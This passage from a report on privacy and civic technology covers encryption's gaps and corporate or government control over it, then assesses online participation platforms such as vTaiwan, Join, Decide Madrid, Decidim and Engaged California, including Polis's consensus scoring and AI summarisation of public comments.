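End-to-end encryption hides a message's contents but not the fact that it was sent. WhatsApp's servers still handle metadata, which is information about who contacts whom and when. Metadata can be revealing, for example when it shows a call to a cancer clinic followed by several to relatives. Michael Hayden, a former head of the National Security Agency, said, "We kill people based on metadata." None of the 60 participants mentioned metadata as worth protecting, and even after a hint, all but two thought it less sensitive than the contents of messages.

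HTTPS has similar gaps. An internet provider can often still see which site someone visits, and the site can pass the visitor's data to advertisers. A certificate shows that the visitor has reached the domain in the address bar, but it doesn't show that the owner is honest, and criminals can get certificates too. By one estimate that Aas and colleagues cite, more than half of phishing sites, which impersonate real companies to steal passwords, used HTTPS by 2018.

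AI has recently created another gap. Encrypted messaging assumes that only the participants can see the content at each end (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026, *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*). An AI agent that reads the screen or notifications on someone's phone breaks that assumption without breaking the encryption. In November 2026, Signal released an update, on by default, to restrict such access (Klosowski, 2026, *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*).

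### Dependence on a few companies

When a few companies control the default, website owners have to follow their decisions. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that from 15 March 2027, Chrome would stop trusting certificates that depend on an authority's P-256 key. The change is part of a move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Chrome will show a full-page warning for sites that still use these certificates. Simons (2026), in *Chrome will start showing a full-page warning for some websites in March*, notes that Google's decision came shortly after the American government warned of a threat to digital security. The change may well be a sensible precaution, but one company set the deadline and gave the affected websites 102 days to meet it.

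A few companies are also easier for governments to pressure than millions of separate users. Police and child-protection groups argue that end-to-end encryption stops companies from finding images of child abuse. Security engineers reply that criminals and hostile states could exploit any special access given to the police. In February 2025, after a reported secret order from the British government, Apple stopped offering new British users Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts most iCloud backups end to end.

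Lawmakers elsewhere are considering new rules. A European Union proposal against child abuse material, which opponents call "Chat Control", was still controversial in July 2026 (Euronews, *Is the EU's 'Chat Control' the end of private messaging in Europe?*, 2026). Techdirt reported in June 2026 that the US Congress was preparing to vote on the KIDS Act, a package of child-safety bills that included new rules for encrypted communications (Techdirt, *encryption*).

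A company can also withdraw encryption for its own reasons. Meta, which owns both WhatsApp and Instagram, added optional end-to-end encryption to Instagram in 2023 and removed it on 8 May 2026. It said that very few people had switched the encryption on, and advised anyone who wanted it to use WhatsApp. Instagram can now read the messages, photographs and voice notes that people send each other, according to Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back*. *The Rollback of Instagram Encryption, and What It Means for Survivor Safety* warns that this matters particularly for survivors of domestic violence.

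Sifaoui (2026) objects in *Built to fail* that low use was predictable, because the setting was off by default and available only in some regions. Meta's explanation may be sincere, but low use of an optional setting is weak evidence that people don't want encryption. Nearly everyone on WhatsApp uses it, and few of them would have looked for the setting if it had been optional.

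## Taiwan's vTaiwan and Join platforms, 2014 to 2026

WhatsApp's encryption succeeded through an app update alone, but online consultation needs officials to act on the results. Taiwan has had two such consultation platforms since 2015. Volunteers ran vTaiwan, which became famous abroad and then lost most of its influence at home. The government ran Join, a petition site that drew less foreign attention but became part of how ministries work.

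### A minister's request

In March 2014, students and civic groups occupied Taiwan's parliament to stop a trade agreement with China that they thought the government was pushing through without proper scrutiny. The occupation lasted 24 days and became known as the Sunflower Movement. Members of g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a volunteer community that had been building better versions of government websites since 2012, broadcast the protest online.

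The government then tried to win back public trust by working with the protesters. In December 2014, according to Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021), the minister Jaclyn Tsai went to a g0v event and asked for volunteers to build a platform where the whole country could discuss policy. The volunteers built vTaiwan, the government funded it, and a government-affiliated legal institute put proposals into plain language. Audrey Tang, a prominent member of g0v, joined the government as digital minister in 2016.

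### What happened with Uber

Uber had entered Taiwan in 2013 with little regard for the existing rules, and taxi drivers wanted the government to stop it. vTaiwan took up the issue in August 2015, in four stages:

1. **Proposal.** People could suggest topics at a weekly meeting, but a case went ahead only if both the volunteers and the relevant part of government agreed. Several government bodies had asked for this one.
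2. **Opinion.** Organisers published background documents, and people voted on one another's statements using Polis. The organisers invited taxi and Uber drivers directly and advertised on Facebook to reach a wider range of people.
3. **Reflection.** Drivers, companies, officials and members of the public discussed the results at a two-hour public meeting.
4. **Legislation.** Organisers and officials turned the points of rough agreement into proposed rules.

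Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) report in *Polis* that close to 2,000 people took part in the online stage. Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, puts the number above 4,500. The lower figure is probably more reliable because Small and colleagues developed the software and analysed the votes.

Participants split into two groups, for and against Uber. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) reports that the group against was about twice as large. But both groups supported liability insurance for drivers, fair regulation and better taxis. Almost all participants approved of seven statements, including that private passenger vehicles should be registered and that drivers should be free to work for several fleets. Tang took these statements into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and the government adopted rules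 along those lines.

*Uber Stays in Taiwan, But at a Price*, in Taiwan Business TOPICS, describes how the dispute continued. Uber ran up many millions of Taiwan dollars in fines before agreeing with the transport ministry in early 2017 to work through car-rental companies. Taxi firms complained that this was still a taxi service, but with lower fares. In 2019, with an election approaching, the ministry added an "Uber clause" that allowed rental cars to charge only by the hour or day. Uber then joined a government taxi programme, which brought its fares close to those of ordinary taxis. By late November, at most 3,000 of its 12,000 drivers had the taxi licence plates they needed.

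The consultation had not settled whether ride-hailing was a different kind of service from taxis, as Uber's supporters thought, or unfair competition for them, as its opponents thought. Both sides could agree that regulation should be "fair" because each could decide what that meant. vTaiwan probably helped the government find rules that both sides could accept in 2016, but the taxi industry's political influence mattered more in 2019.

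### How Polis finds agreement

A Polis participant sees one short statement at a time and chooses agree, disagree or pass. She can add a statement of her own but can't reply to anyone else's. Tang argues that this greatly reduces the motivation for trolling. The software then works with the votes alone, without analysing the wording of the statements:

1. **Make a table.** Each row is a person and each column a statement. Agreement counts as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. The software leaves out people with fewer than seven votes and fills each remaining gap with the average vote on that statement.
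2. **Draw a map.** A standard technique called principal component analysis finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most, and places each person on a flat map. People who vote alike end up close together.
3. **Find groups.** The software tries dividing the map into two, three, four and five clusters, and picks the number that separates people best.
4. **Score the statements.** It looks for statements that every group tends to support.

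For the score, the software estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with a statement, then multiplies the estimates together. If *A* people in a group agree out of *V* who voted, the estimate for that group is

(*A* + 1) / (*V* + 2).

The added 1 and 2 put the estimate at one half when nobody has voted, and stop one or two early votes from pushing it to 0 or 1. Passes count towards *V*, so they lower the score. Suppose that two groups each cast 98 votes on three statements:

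| Statement | Group 1 agrees | Group 2 agrees | Agreement overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 98 | 62 of 98 | 72% | 0.81 × 0.63 = 0.51 |
| B | 98 of 98 | 44 of 98 | 72% | 0.99 × 0.45 = 0.45 |
| C | 98 of 98 | 9 of 98 | 55% | 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.10 |

Statements A and B have the same number of supporters, but A scores higher because its support is more even across groups. A majority also supports C, but it scores very low because one group almost unanimously rejects it. The low score is deliberate. *Group Informed Consensus*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, says that even one small group can keep a statement's score low if it is united. If all 180 people in one group agree with a statement and none of the 18 people in another do, it scores about 0.05, although 91% of voters support it.

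This protects minorities, but it makes the result depend heavily on how the software divides people into groups. More groups also lower the score, so 80% agreement in every group gives about 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five.

The groups are less certain than they look on the map. In the Uber conversation, the map's two directions captured 22% and 6.2% of the variation in votes, so almost 72% of it doesn't appear. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) objects that principal component analysis wasn't designed for this kind of data, and questions whether the clustering method suits the purpose. Filling in missing votes with averages also pulls people who vote little towards the middle, so Polis moves them back outwards. If someone has voted on 25 of 100 statements, for example, Polis doubles her distance from the centre. Small and colleagues themselves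 call this correction "somewhat ad hoc".

*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 Polis conversations from several countries. Polis starts each new calculation from the previous one, so the groups it reports depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff was able to recalculate the number of groups from the final votes alone for 112 conversations, and the result matched the reported number in 70 of them. The new numbers aren't necessarily better, but a headline such as "the public fell into two camps" could easily have been different. Polis also can't report just one group, however much people agree, and it can't report more than five.

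Organisers also influence the discussion, because they write the opening statements and can remove those that participants add. In the Uber case, participants submitted nearly 200 statements, and moderators removed those that were unclear, off topic or repetitive, leaving 98. The software did not yet have a way to decide which statements to show first, so Small and colleagues advised organisers to keep the list short.

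The Uber result is still meaningful, because with 1,238 people left in the analysis, broad support for insurance would probably have shown up under any sensible grouping. There is less evidence that Polis is better than the alternatives. Gelauff cites a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat in which people felt better represented by a summary produced by another method than by the one from Polis.

### The disputed success rate

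vTaiwan's supporters often say that 80% of its cases led to government action. In August 2018, its website gave that figure for 26 cases, according to MIT Technology Review. vTaiwan's *Where do we go as a society?* (2023) gives the same percentage for "more than 28", and Participedia counts thirty issues. These totals are compatible, since people counted at different times and vTaiwan's later figure is only a minimum. They also suggest that very few new cases followed the first 26.

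Sources differ on what the 80% means. vTaiwan claims "decisive government action", which could cover anything from a new guideline to a law. *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, a chapter of the book *Plurality* that Tang co-wrote, calls it "legislative action". Participedia says the government has carried out over 80% of vTaiwan's proposals. Noveck's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* describes the 26 cases as 26 pieces of national legislation.

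Whether one early vTaiwan case counts as a success depends on whether the measure is government action or legislation. By 2016, officials, merchants and child-protection groups had argued for about four years over how to legalise online alcohol sales. Around 450 people discussed the problem on vTaiwan and within weeks recommended that buyers pay by credit card and collect their orders from convenience stores, where staff could check their age. The government put this into a bill and sent it to parliament in late April. A new administration then took office and withdrew all pending bills, and this one never became law.

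The percentage also excludes every topic that the government didn't want to discuss, because a case needed official support to begin. An 80% rate is still respectable for problems that ministries already hoped to solve, but it is little evidence of what would happen if citizens raised something unwelcome. Chia-liang Kao, a co-founder of g0v, argued in 2018 that the government should have used vTaiwan for pension and labour reform, which mattered to far more people than the digital economy.

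Participedia gives 200,000 as the size of vTaiwan's mailing list, though several accounts report it as the number of participants. It says individual Polis discussions drew between 350 and 2,300 people. Even if each of the 26 cases had drawn 2,300 people and no one had taken part twice, the total would be about 60,000.

### Why vTaiwan declined

Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan, told the Daily Beast that no major decision had used it since 2018. Noveck, who had championed the project, quoted him and conceded that its early success hadn't lasted. Hsu, who had called vTaiwan "a tiger without teeth" in 2018, thought legislators didn't take its recommendations seriously because nobody had to adopt them.

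*Plurality* attributes the decline to several causes: the pandemic stopped face-to-face meetings, the process demanded a great deal of unpaid work, its subjects were narrow, and the government had no duty to respond. If Hsu's date is right, the decline began two years before the pandemic, though the pandemic may well have prevented a recovery. Volunteer fatigue is a more plausible early cause, because each case took months of research, recruitment and meetings.

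The lack of a duty to respond can't be the whole explanation either, because the government acted on many of vTaiwan's early cases even though vTaiwan never had binding powers. vTaiwan didn't need such powers while a minister wanted the results. A duty to respond might have mattered most after 2016, when vTaiwan had to compete for attention under a government with other priorities. By 2018, the ruling-party legislator Karen Yu was saying that vTaiwan had at times come "close to death". Liu and Chiang (2024), in *Civic Technology and Its Role in Digital Democracy*, a report for Taiwan's digital ministry, warn that partnerships between governments and volunteer technologists are vulnerable to changes in political will.

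Accounts conflict over whether officials had to take part at all. The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* says that a government unit ran the process and that participation by the relevant agencies' staff was mandatory. MIT Technology Review says that g0v ran it and that the government could ignore the outcome. Most of the conflict disappears once the periods are separated:

| Period | What officials had to do |
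|---|---|
| 2015 to late 2016 | Nothing, unless their agency had chosen to take up a case |
| From November 2016 | Each ministry had to appoint an officer for public participation, and staff had to engage once a case began, but the government could refuse a topic or reject the result |
| By 2025 | Nothing, because vTaiwan no longer had direct government support |

The claim about who ran vTaiwan is harder to reconcile with most accounts, which describe g0v volunteers as the organisers throughout. The Public Digital Innovation Space (PDIS), a government unit that opened in 2016, worked closely with vTaiwan.

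People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* describes today's vTaiwan as an entirely volunteer-driven "civic laboratory" for trying out new methods. In 2023 it took part in an OpenAI project on public input to AI. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports on a vTaiwan discussion of AI regulation in December 2024 that drew 104 voters online and 44 people to a workshop in Taipei. Polis divided the online voters into five groups, the most it allows, averaging about 21 people each. According to Democracy Technologies, the government still used Polis in 2023, when the digital ministry held its own consultations on the risks of AI.

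### Join and the officials who answer petitions

Join and vTaiwan began within months of each other, though Join is often called vTaiwan's successor. The National Development Council, a government planning agency, launched Join on 10 February 2015, after conferences held in response to the Sunflower protests. Join is best known for its petitions. If more than 5,000 people sign one within 60 days, the responsible agency has two months to reply with an explanation, but it doesn't have to agree to the petition. The duty to reply comes from the platform's official guidelines, according to Taipei Times (2019).

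A duty to reply had not been enough in Estonia, where Osale.ee's coordinators had little time for the site. Join had similar trouble at first. *The Missing Half of Open Government* (Berman, Lin and Griffin, 2025) describes staff who could spare only a fraction of their time, changed from one meeting to the next and had no way to work with other ministries on a shared problem.

In November 2016, the premier approved a plan by Tang and PDIS to fix this and ordered every agency to appoint at least one Participation Officer. The officers are existing civil servants, so the government didn't have to create new posts. PDIS looked for people who already worked well across departments and trained them to run discussions. The officers contact petitioners, find out what they want and bring in the relevant ministries. The network eventually covered 32 ministries.

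The officers meet monthly and vote on which petitions deserve a collaborative workshop. They can also propose problems from their own ministries, which gives officials a reason to value the system. A workshop lasts one day but takes one to three months to prepare. The petitioner, officials, businesses and other affected people present their views in the morning and work on solutions in small groups in the afternoon. The organisers usually broadcast the event or publish a transcript, partly to ease suspicions of private influence.

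Between 2015 and 2020, people submitted 9,228 petitions, and 210 of them (2.3%) reached the threshold. The officers and their predecessors held 80 workshops over roughly the same period, some of which were about ministries' own proposals, so most successful petitions probably received only a written answer. By June 2022, 289 petitions had qualified, or about 39 a year. The White House's We the People site had a comparable load of about 55 a year, but its staff struggled to answer on time. Taiwan spread the work across ministries and made named people responsible for it.

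Join also reaches far more people than vTaiwan did. *Plurality* estimates that half the population has used it at some point and that it averages 11,000 visitors a day. The daily figure, about one resident in 2,100, is a better guide to routine use. Active users are unrepresentative of the population. In a 2020 government survey, 83% were aged 20 to 49 and 76% had a university degree.

Much of what Join does is simpler than what made vTaiwan famous. Join sometimes uses Polis, but Bertelsmann Stiftung finds little in-depth discussion in its petition process. Signatures alone can't show what the public wants. Tang recalled two petitions with about 8,000 signatures each, one asking to move Taiwan to Japan's time zone and the other asking to keep the current one.

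### What the replies have led to

Some petitions have changed policy. In 2017, a designer complained on Join that the online tax system was "explosively user-hostile". The finance ministry's Participation Officer brought the complaint to the monthly meeting. Users, officials and contractors then built paper models of a better system in four workshops. The new system opened in time for the 2018 tax season. In a later poll, 77% of people filing online said they finished within 20 minutes. Berman and colleagues say that filing used to take hours, but they give no comparable survey from before the change.

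Another 2017 petition, written by a 16-year-old for a civics assignment, asked for a ban on single-use utensils. Manufacturers at the workshop said they had entered the business to protect people from hepatitis B and were already looking for new materials. From July 2019, the government stopped about 8,000 schools, offices, shops and restaurant chains from giving plastic straws to customers eating in, which removed an estimated 100 million straws a year. Bertelsmann Stiftung describes a third success, in which 6,100 people supported a proposal for easier access to menstrual cups and the authorities approved it in March 2017.

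These examples are hand-picked, and one of Berman's co-authors, Shu Yang Lin, co-founded PDIS and so helped build the system they praise. Berman and his co-authors suggest that the model suits problems that aren't heavily disputed or that no single ministry owns, and the tax and utensil cases fit that description well. In a broader study, *When does digital democracy work?*, Chen analysed 262 petitions and interviewed officials and citizens, finding that a petition's chances of success depend significantly on its policy area, so a well-organised petition can still fail because of its subject.

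Shorter working hours seem to be a difficult subject. In May 2023, two petitions passed the threshold for an official answer, one for a three-day weekend and the other for a working week of 30 to 35 hours (Taipei Times, 2023). Ministries had to answer both by early July. In November 2025, more than 5,700 people signed another petition for a four-day week, and the labour minister said the government was considering opinions from all sides (Taipei Times, 2025). He had until 7 December to reply.

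## Participation platforms in cities and states outside Taiwan, 2015 to 2026

Taiwan's Join platform lasted because ministries had to answer petitions and had specific officials assigned to do it. Other governments have tried different ways of giving online participation more influence. Madrid let residents force a public vote, Barcelona asked its residents to help write the city's plan, and California put its platform into law. Since 2025, some American governments have also used AI to summarise what people write, which could do much of the work that earlier platforms lacked the staff time for.

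### Madrid and the 1% rule

Spain's 2015 local elections brought new left-wing movements to power in Madrid and Barcelona. Both had grown out of mass protests in 2011 and had promised more direct democracy. In September 2015, Madrid's new government, led by Manuela Carmena, opened a site called Decide Madrid. It ran on Consul, software that the city wrote and released as open source. Residents could propose laws, debate, answer consultations and help decide how to spend part of the city's budget.

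A proposal went to a public vote if 1% of registered voters, or about 26,000 people, supported it online. Residents could vote by post, at a polling station or online. People Powered's *Spotlight* calls this vote binding, but also explains that a winning proposal then went to the city council to become law. The vote's effect therefore depended on a council majority willing to honour the result.

Very few proposals on Decide Madrid, the city's participation site, passed the threshold for a public vote. At least two did, and voters approved both in February 2017. One called for a single ticket for all public transport, and the other for a more sustainable city. But a regional body sets Madrid's fares, so the city couldn't introduce the ticket by itself. According to The GovLab's *Learning from Decide Madrid* (2022), an evaluation that the city commissioned, the site had nearly 400,000 registered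 users within three years, but only one of 28,000 proposals became policy.

The threshold was very high for a site of that size. If each of 400,000 users had supported ten proposals, spread evenly over all 28,000, each proposal would have had about 143 supporters and needed more than 180 times as many to reach a vote. Support is never that even, but a proposer still had to stand out among thousands of others. Join requires only 5,000 signatures, from a much larger population. Madrid's rule kept officials from being overwhelmed by petitions, as the White House was, but almost no proposers got a result.

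Democracy Technologies also reports that users often didn't know whether the city had considered their proposals or why it had rejected them. Only the participatory budget, in which residents chose projects for the city to pay for, had an established way to follow what happened to a proposal. The city set aside €50 million to €100 million a year for it, so winning projects had funding, much as FixMyStreet reports went to councils that already had repair crews.

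The users were also older than one might expect for a website. By their self-reported ages, fewer than 6% were under 30. The GovLab suggests that young people may have stayed away because they hadn't heard of the site or because proposals achieved so little. A forum discussion, *What happened to participatory democracy platforms?*, quotes Beth Noveck, The GovLab's founder, as saying that sign-ups later "declined dramatically".

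A conservative-led government replaced Carmena's in 2019. It kept Decide Madrid running and paid for The GovLab's evaluation. But the participatory budget was halved, and the new government ended an experiment in which residents chosen by lot reviewed the leading proposals. It later promised to improve the site, partly by using AI to classify what citizens wrote and make sure they got an adequate response, according to the Open Government Partnership, which tracks such promises. The partnership's *Improvement of the decide Madrid platform* called the plan a positive change that would not create any binding or institutionalised change in government.

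### Barcelona and the city plan

Barcelona opened its site in February 2016 under its new mayor, the housing activist Ada Colau. The site first ran on Consul's code, but the city soon replaced this with its own open-source software, Decidim, which is Catalan for "we decide".

The main difference was what the city did with proposals. Barcelona first used the site to help write its plan for the next four years, combining online proposals with public meetings. Residents made roughly 10,000 proposals, and the city said it had accepted most of them. A proposal didn't need 26,000 supporters, because officials reviewed the proposals as part of writing the plan.

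Barcelona made a more modest promise than Madrid did, but one it could keep. Its acceptance rate can't be compared directly with Madrid's one success in 28,000, because accepting an idea into a plan is much easier than passing it as a law, and the city probably already intended to carry out some of the ideas it accepted.

Consul and Decidim both spread well beyond Spain. Consul Democracy, the organisation that now looks after Consul, says other Spanish municipalities adopted it first and it then reached Latin America. Helsinki and New York have used Decidim, and the European Union used it for its Conference on the Future of Europe in 2021 and 2022. Open-source code makes the software easier to adopt, but a city that copies it doesn't also get Madrid's budget or Barcelona's planning process.

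A non-profit association has governed Decidim since 2019, with Barcelona's council as an important partner. Organisations that use the software are expected to follow a "social contract", which includes being transparent and telling participants what became of their proposals. The city kept the platform when the Socialist Jaume Collboni became mayor in 2023. This was an easier test than Madrid's change of government, because Collboni's party had governed in coalition with Colau's for much of the previous eight years.

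### A month of discussion in Bowling Green

In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, held one of the largest local consultations in the United States. Forecasts suggested that the area's population would double by 2050, and Doug Gorman, the elected head of Warren County's government, wanted residents to help plan for the growth. The county used Polis, the voting software behind vTaiwan's best-known consultations, and Jigsaw, a Google research unit, supplied AI tools to sort the results.

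Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, attributes much of the turnout to work done before the site opened. Clergy, teachers, business owners and the heads of neighbourhood associations met residents in living rooms across the city and county. People needed an invitation from someone they trusted and some confidence that leaders would listen.

In one month, 7,890 people took part and cast more than a million votes on one another's ideas. Lukensmeyer puts participation at about 10% of the population, which is right for the city alone. For all of Warren County, which had about 135,000 residents in the 2020 census, it would be nearly 6%. Either figure is very high for a local consultation.

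Lukensmeyer says the participants closely matched the community's demographics, but gives no breakdown by age, income or race. Even with a close match, the sample wouldn't be random, because people chose whether to join. A 40-year-old who took part was probably more interested in local politics than the average 40-year-old in the county.

Residents submitted about 2,000 ideas, which the AI divided into 3,940 concepts under twelve topics and seventy subtopics. Participants cast about 130 votes each on average, enough to cover at most 7% of the ideas. Polis therefore had to place people on its map using their votes on a small share of the ideas.

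One theme the AI picked out was that residents wanted Bowling Green to have its own identity instead of copying Nashville, the much larger city to its south. Lukensmeyer takes this as evidence that the software understood the local context. It may have, but residents had presumably mentioned Nashville themselves, and a person reading the comments would probably have noticed the theme too.

The consultation's effects are much less clear. Lukensmeyer says that it gave Gorman and other leaders a mandate, but she names no county decision that resulted from it. She ends by asking how leaders will make later decisions match the results and whether they will go back to residents as the work proceeds. Eighteen months is too soon to judge a plan for 2050, but if the county had promised to publish its answer to each main recommendation, residents could have checked by then whether it had done so.

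### California's fire survivors

California's government had been preparing a platform called Engaged California before the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. Its first topic was going to be social media rules for young people, but the state switched to fire recovery only weeks before the launch, according to The Democracy Column. Audrey Tang, who had worked on both of Taiwan's platforms, advised the project.

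California announced the consultation in February 2025. People affected by the fires first said which issues mattered most. Staff reviewed the answers and planned a second round, in which participants discussed possible solutions online. Staff then published an action plan. Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that more than 900 people took part, writing over 1,300 comments and weighing 19 policy options.

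Other accounts give much larger numbers. Lukensmeyer writes that tens of thousands of Californians joined the first phase, and a report based on the governor's announcement mentions "thousands of local voices". The lower figure is more credible because it comes from the organisers, who would have benefited from reporting a higher one. The larger figures may include people who only signed up for updates.

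In *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, Weinberg (2025) reviewed the fire consultation for Carnegie California, one of the state's partners. The discussions stayed civil, and he thought it sensible to keep them short and in writing because many participants had lost their homes. But short written discussions generally can't settle difficult trade-offs. He recommended paying participants, which the rules had prevented, and having the results evaluated independently.

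Language was another problem. The site offered its information in eight languages, including Spanish, Korean and Armenian, and people could comment in their own language. But it didn't translate the comments, so Korean and Spanish speakers in the same discussion might be unable to read each other's comments.

*LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild*, from the California Office of Data and Innovation, says the survivors' priorities will "inform and guide" state and local officials. In a 2026 newspaper article, Marino and Weinberg go further and say the plan is "visibly shaping decisions" on burying power lines, fire-resistant building standards and faster permits. Jeffery Marino runs the office responsible for the platform, so this is not an independent assessment. Officials would have considered all three measures after a major fire anyway. To show that the consultation mattered,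 the state would need to identify a decision that changed because of it, such as a measure officials adopted after planning to leave it out.

### Asking the whole state about AI

In May 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom opened Engaged California to all Californians to discuss AI and its effects on the economy. The partners and advisers included Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Berggruen Institute, according to *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2026).

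The results came out on 13 October. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: making AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. One participant wanted openness about data centres, and another wanted companies to test models for bias before releasing them.

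Broad themes like these have the same weakness as the call for "fair" regulation in Taiwan's Uber case. Nearly everyone can support accountability, but legislators have to decide who is liable, for which harms and up to what amount. The governor's office said the recommendations would help guide policy and add to its existing framework, which includes SB 53, a transparency law for advanced AI that Newsom signed in 2025, before the discussion began.

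### What California's law requires

Engaged California began as a project of one governor, whose term ends in January 2027. The bill's author, Jacqui Irwin, argued that a new administration could cut or close it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2103* (2026). Newsom signed the bill on 19 September 2026, and the programme becomes a legal part of the Office of Data and Innovation on 1 January 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 2103* (2026) gives each party a fairly limited role:

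| Who | What the law provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Data and Innovation | Must maintain the platform and, for each funded topic, seek a diverse group of participants | Whether any consultation takes place |
| The leader of either legislative chamber, or the Government Operations secretary | May choose a topic on which the state could reasonably act | Whether the public's own topics are ever chosen |
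| State agencies with relevant knowledge | Must help with outreach and supply data | Whether to answer or adopt a recommendation |
| The office's director | Must report every year on whether the state carried out earlier recommendations and whether they helped | What happens if it didn't |

Unlike users of Join or Decide Madrid, residents can't start a discussion themselves. As with vTaiwan, the topics will therefore mostly be problems that officials already want help with.

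Like California's rule on Do Not Track, the duty to report requires disclosure but not action. The new law may work better because the reports go to a committee of legislators who help decide the programme's budget. They can at least ask why a recommendation has been listed as "not implemented" three years in a row. No report on the programme has yet come due under the new law.

The law also provides no new money. A consultation can go ahead only if the legislature funds it specifically, another state body pays for it, or the governor has declared a state of emergency. Money left from the 2026–27 budget can be spent the following year. Charities and other outside groups may contribute, but can't help choose the topic or take part in the discussion. An early draft would have let the programme use such funds without yearly approval, but legislators removed that provision.

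The office says it can run the programme within its existing resources. Its proposed budget for 2025–26, $17.6 million and 65 positions according to the California Department of Finance, covers all its work, including around 60 projects with other departments. In April 2026, the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee noted that the office had a backlog and that Engaged California was one of two projects using a lot of its resources.

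Other California agencies may have to do much of the work. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 2103* (2026) estimated that helping with consultations could plausibly cost them more than $150,000 a year in total, and the bill gave them no money for it. Estonia's officials neglected Osale.ee when it was added to their normal jobs. California's agencies now have a legal duty to help, but they have the same reason as Estonia's officials to do as little as possible.

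### What local officials think of these tools

Most American local governments are far from running a consultation like Bowling Green's. CivicPulse, a non-profit research group, surveyed 1,399 elected local officials between 3 September and 20 October 2025. It drew names at random from lists of school board members and of officials in places with at least 1,000 people, and sent invitations by email. The results appear in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Polarization in America* (2025).

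Officials reported which tools their communities currently used. They also rated the impact each tool "could have on civic participation in your community", whether or not their community used it, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

| Tool | Expect a positive impact | Use it |
|---|---|---|
| Digital community calendars | 80% | 60% |
| Recordings of board meetings | 75% | 68% |
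| Live broadcasts of board meetings | 74% | 67% |
| Online polls | 51% | 31% |
| Chatbots or AI assistants | 22% | 3% |

The most popular tools only provide information. Officials were much less enthusiastic about polls of residents, which may produce answers officials don't want. The survey defined engagement mainly as sharing information with residents, so it can't show how many officials would welcome an online debate.

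The 22% also may not apply to software that summarises comments, because officials were asked about chatbots that handle residents' requests. Only 3% of the sample, about 42 people, had any relevant experience. The survey's questions about young people showed a similar pattern. Overall, 73% of officials expected candidate forums run by young people to have a positive effect, compared with 91% in the few places that had them. Experience may have made officials more positive, or places where officials already liked the idea may have been more likely to try it.

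The report also lists residents' distrust and a lack of staff expertise as obstacles. The evidence comes from written comments and follow-up interviews, so it shows that these problems exist but not how common they are. A school board member in Pennsylvania said people dismissed the district's online surveys as biased, usually because of how the district had distributed them. The district had no central list of residents' email addresses. A commissioner in Hawaii said the county had a "pen-and-paper" culture until about five years earlier, when a few new and often younger employees helped change it.

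### Does cheaper analysis remove the obstacle?

AI can reduce the work of reading comments, which matters most when there are many. If a person needs two minutes to read and label a comment, a million comments would take about 33,000 hours, or a year's work for about 18 people. Previously, a government that couldn't afford this would have had to ignore most of the comments or read only a sample. AI could also translate comments, which would solve the language problem in California's first consultation.

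But the consultations described here were much smaller. At two minutes each, the 1,300 comments from California's fire survivors would take about 43 hours to read, and Bowling Green's 2,000 ideas about 67 hours. Summarizing them well would take longer, but one employee could probably finish either job within a couple of months. The AI was convenient but not necessary for these consultations.

Much of the remaining work is also hard to automate. Bowling Green's organisers spent time in people's living rooms before the site opened, and Taiwan's workshops take a long time to prepare. In Pennsylvania, residents doubted whether the survey had reached the right people, and a better summary of the answers wouldn't reassure them.

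Analysis alone can be enough when an agency already has a duty to act on it, as another project by California's Office of Data and Innovation shows. The office built an AI model that finds unauthorised withdrawals of welfare benefits. The state says the model detects 82% of them, cuts the delay from two months to 72 hours and saves 2,160 staff hours a year, roughly one full-time job. The social services department already had to stop these withdrawals, so faster analysis led directly to faster action. No agency has a similar duty to act on AI summaries of what residents want from fire recovery.

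AI analysis could widen the gap between how much the public says and how much governments act on. If a government can process 100,000 comments as easily as 1,000, it may invite many more people to comment without becoming able to act on more of what they say. In the model of participation described earlier, AI reduces the effort of taking part and of reading the results, but people's belief that taking part makes a difference still depends on what they see happen. Madrid's site attracted hundreds of thousands of users, but most of their proposals came to nothing.

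A much smaller exercise in Fort Collins, Colorado, had a clearer effect. The city had been arguing for years over 165 acres of public land where a stadium once stood. The council asked 20 residents, chosen by lottery to reflect the population, to spend 30 hours discussing the site in person. They received a small payment, meals and help with childcare. The residents recommended combining nature restoration, recreation and space for community events.

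When a rival group collected enough signatures for a public vote on its own plan for the site, the council put the residents' plan on the same ballot. Lukensmeyer, who has spent much of her career promoting public deliberation, reports that 67% of voters supported the residents' plan and 45% supported the rival one, so at least 12% must have voted for both. This is only one case, and the council had a strong reason to seek help because it was stuck. But the residents' recommendations would have been easy to summarise without AI, and they had influence because the council was willing to put them to a vote.

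## Who pays for upkeep after release, 2014 to 2026

Bowling Green's consultation was over in a month, but encryption software needs upkeep for as long as people use it. Someone has to fix security flaws, answer bug reports and keep the program working as phones and computers change. A messaging service also has to pay for servers. Most defensive civic tools are free, and many are designed not to collect the personal data that other free services make money from.

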